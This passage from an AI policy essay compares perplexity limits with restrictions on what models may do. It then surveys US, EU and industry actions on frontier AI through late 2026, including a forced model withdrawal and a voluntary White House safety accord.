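A limit on perplexity restricts how well a model predicts, whatever people use the model for. Such a limit is closer to what Bostrom called stunting than to a function restriction. Unlike data filtering, it doesn't target a particular dangerous subject.

Anthropic's Fable and Mythos share one underlying model, so they have the same pretraining loss, even though Anthropic restricts what Fable may do in biology and cybersecurity. A limit on pretraining loss would permit both or forbid both. It would also treat a model that only ranks documents the same as one that runs commands. The engineer O'Shei (2026) similarly objects in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate* that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to other software.

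A limit on perplexity can conflict with a restriction on function. LawZero's Scientist AI would only state probabilities, but its designers want those probabilities to be as accurate as possible. A perplexity limit might stop it from improving while still letting companies turn a weaker model into an agent. In Aguirre's terms, the perplexity limit restricts intelligence, whereas a function restriction mainly restricts autonomy. A rule that combined them could permit stronger models if they act less independently.

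### What governments had done by December 2026

The US government has intervened mainly in access to models. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) describes a June 2026 executive order that called for a voluntary framework in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare argues that this amounts to a licensing system in practice.

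The withdrawal shows that a government can act quickly against a model that one company controls. But withdrawing a model removes its harmless functions along with any dangerous ones, so it is much less precise than a function restriction.

In September, six AI companies signed an accord at the White House. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight. These commitments concern how companies supervise their work and do not address which functions an AI system may have. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the accord legally binding.

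The European Union's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to restricting functions, because it bans some uses, such as social scoring, and regulates others according to their risk. Aguirre points out that it exempts military AI and is hard to enforce against American companies. The Act also took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law. At the rate METR measured in November 2026, the length of the tasks AI agents can complete would double more than eleven times in that period.

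No government can recall a model that people have already downloaded. The experts in Singapore estimated that downloadable models trail the best closed ones by no more than a year. If that remains true and nobody restricts the release of weights, limits on the leading companies' systems would keep a new ability from the public for about a year at most. Aguirre's licensed chips could extend this period, because people still need hardware to run a large model they have downloaded, but the licensing would have to be in place before the chips were sold.
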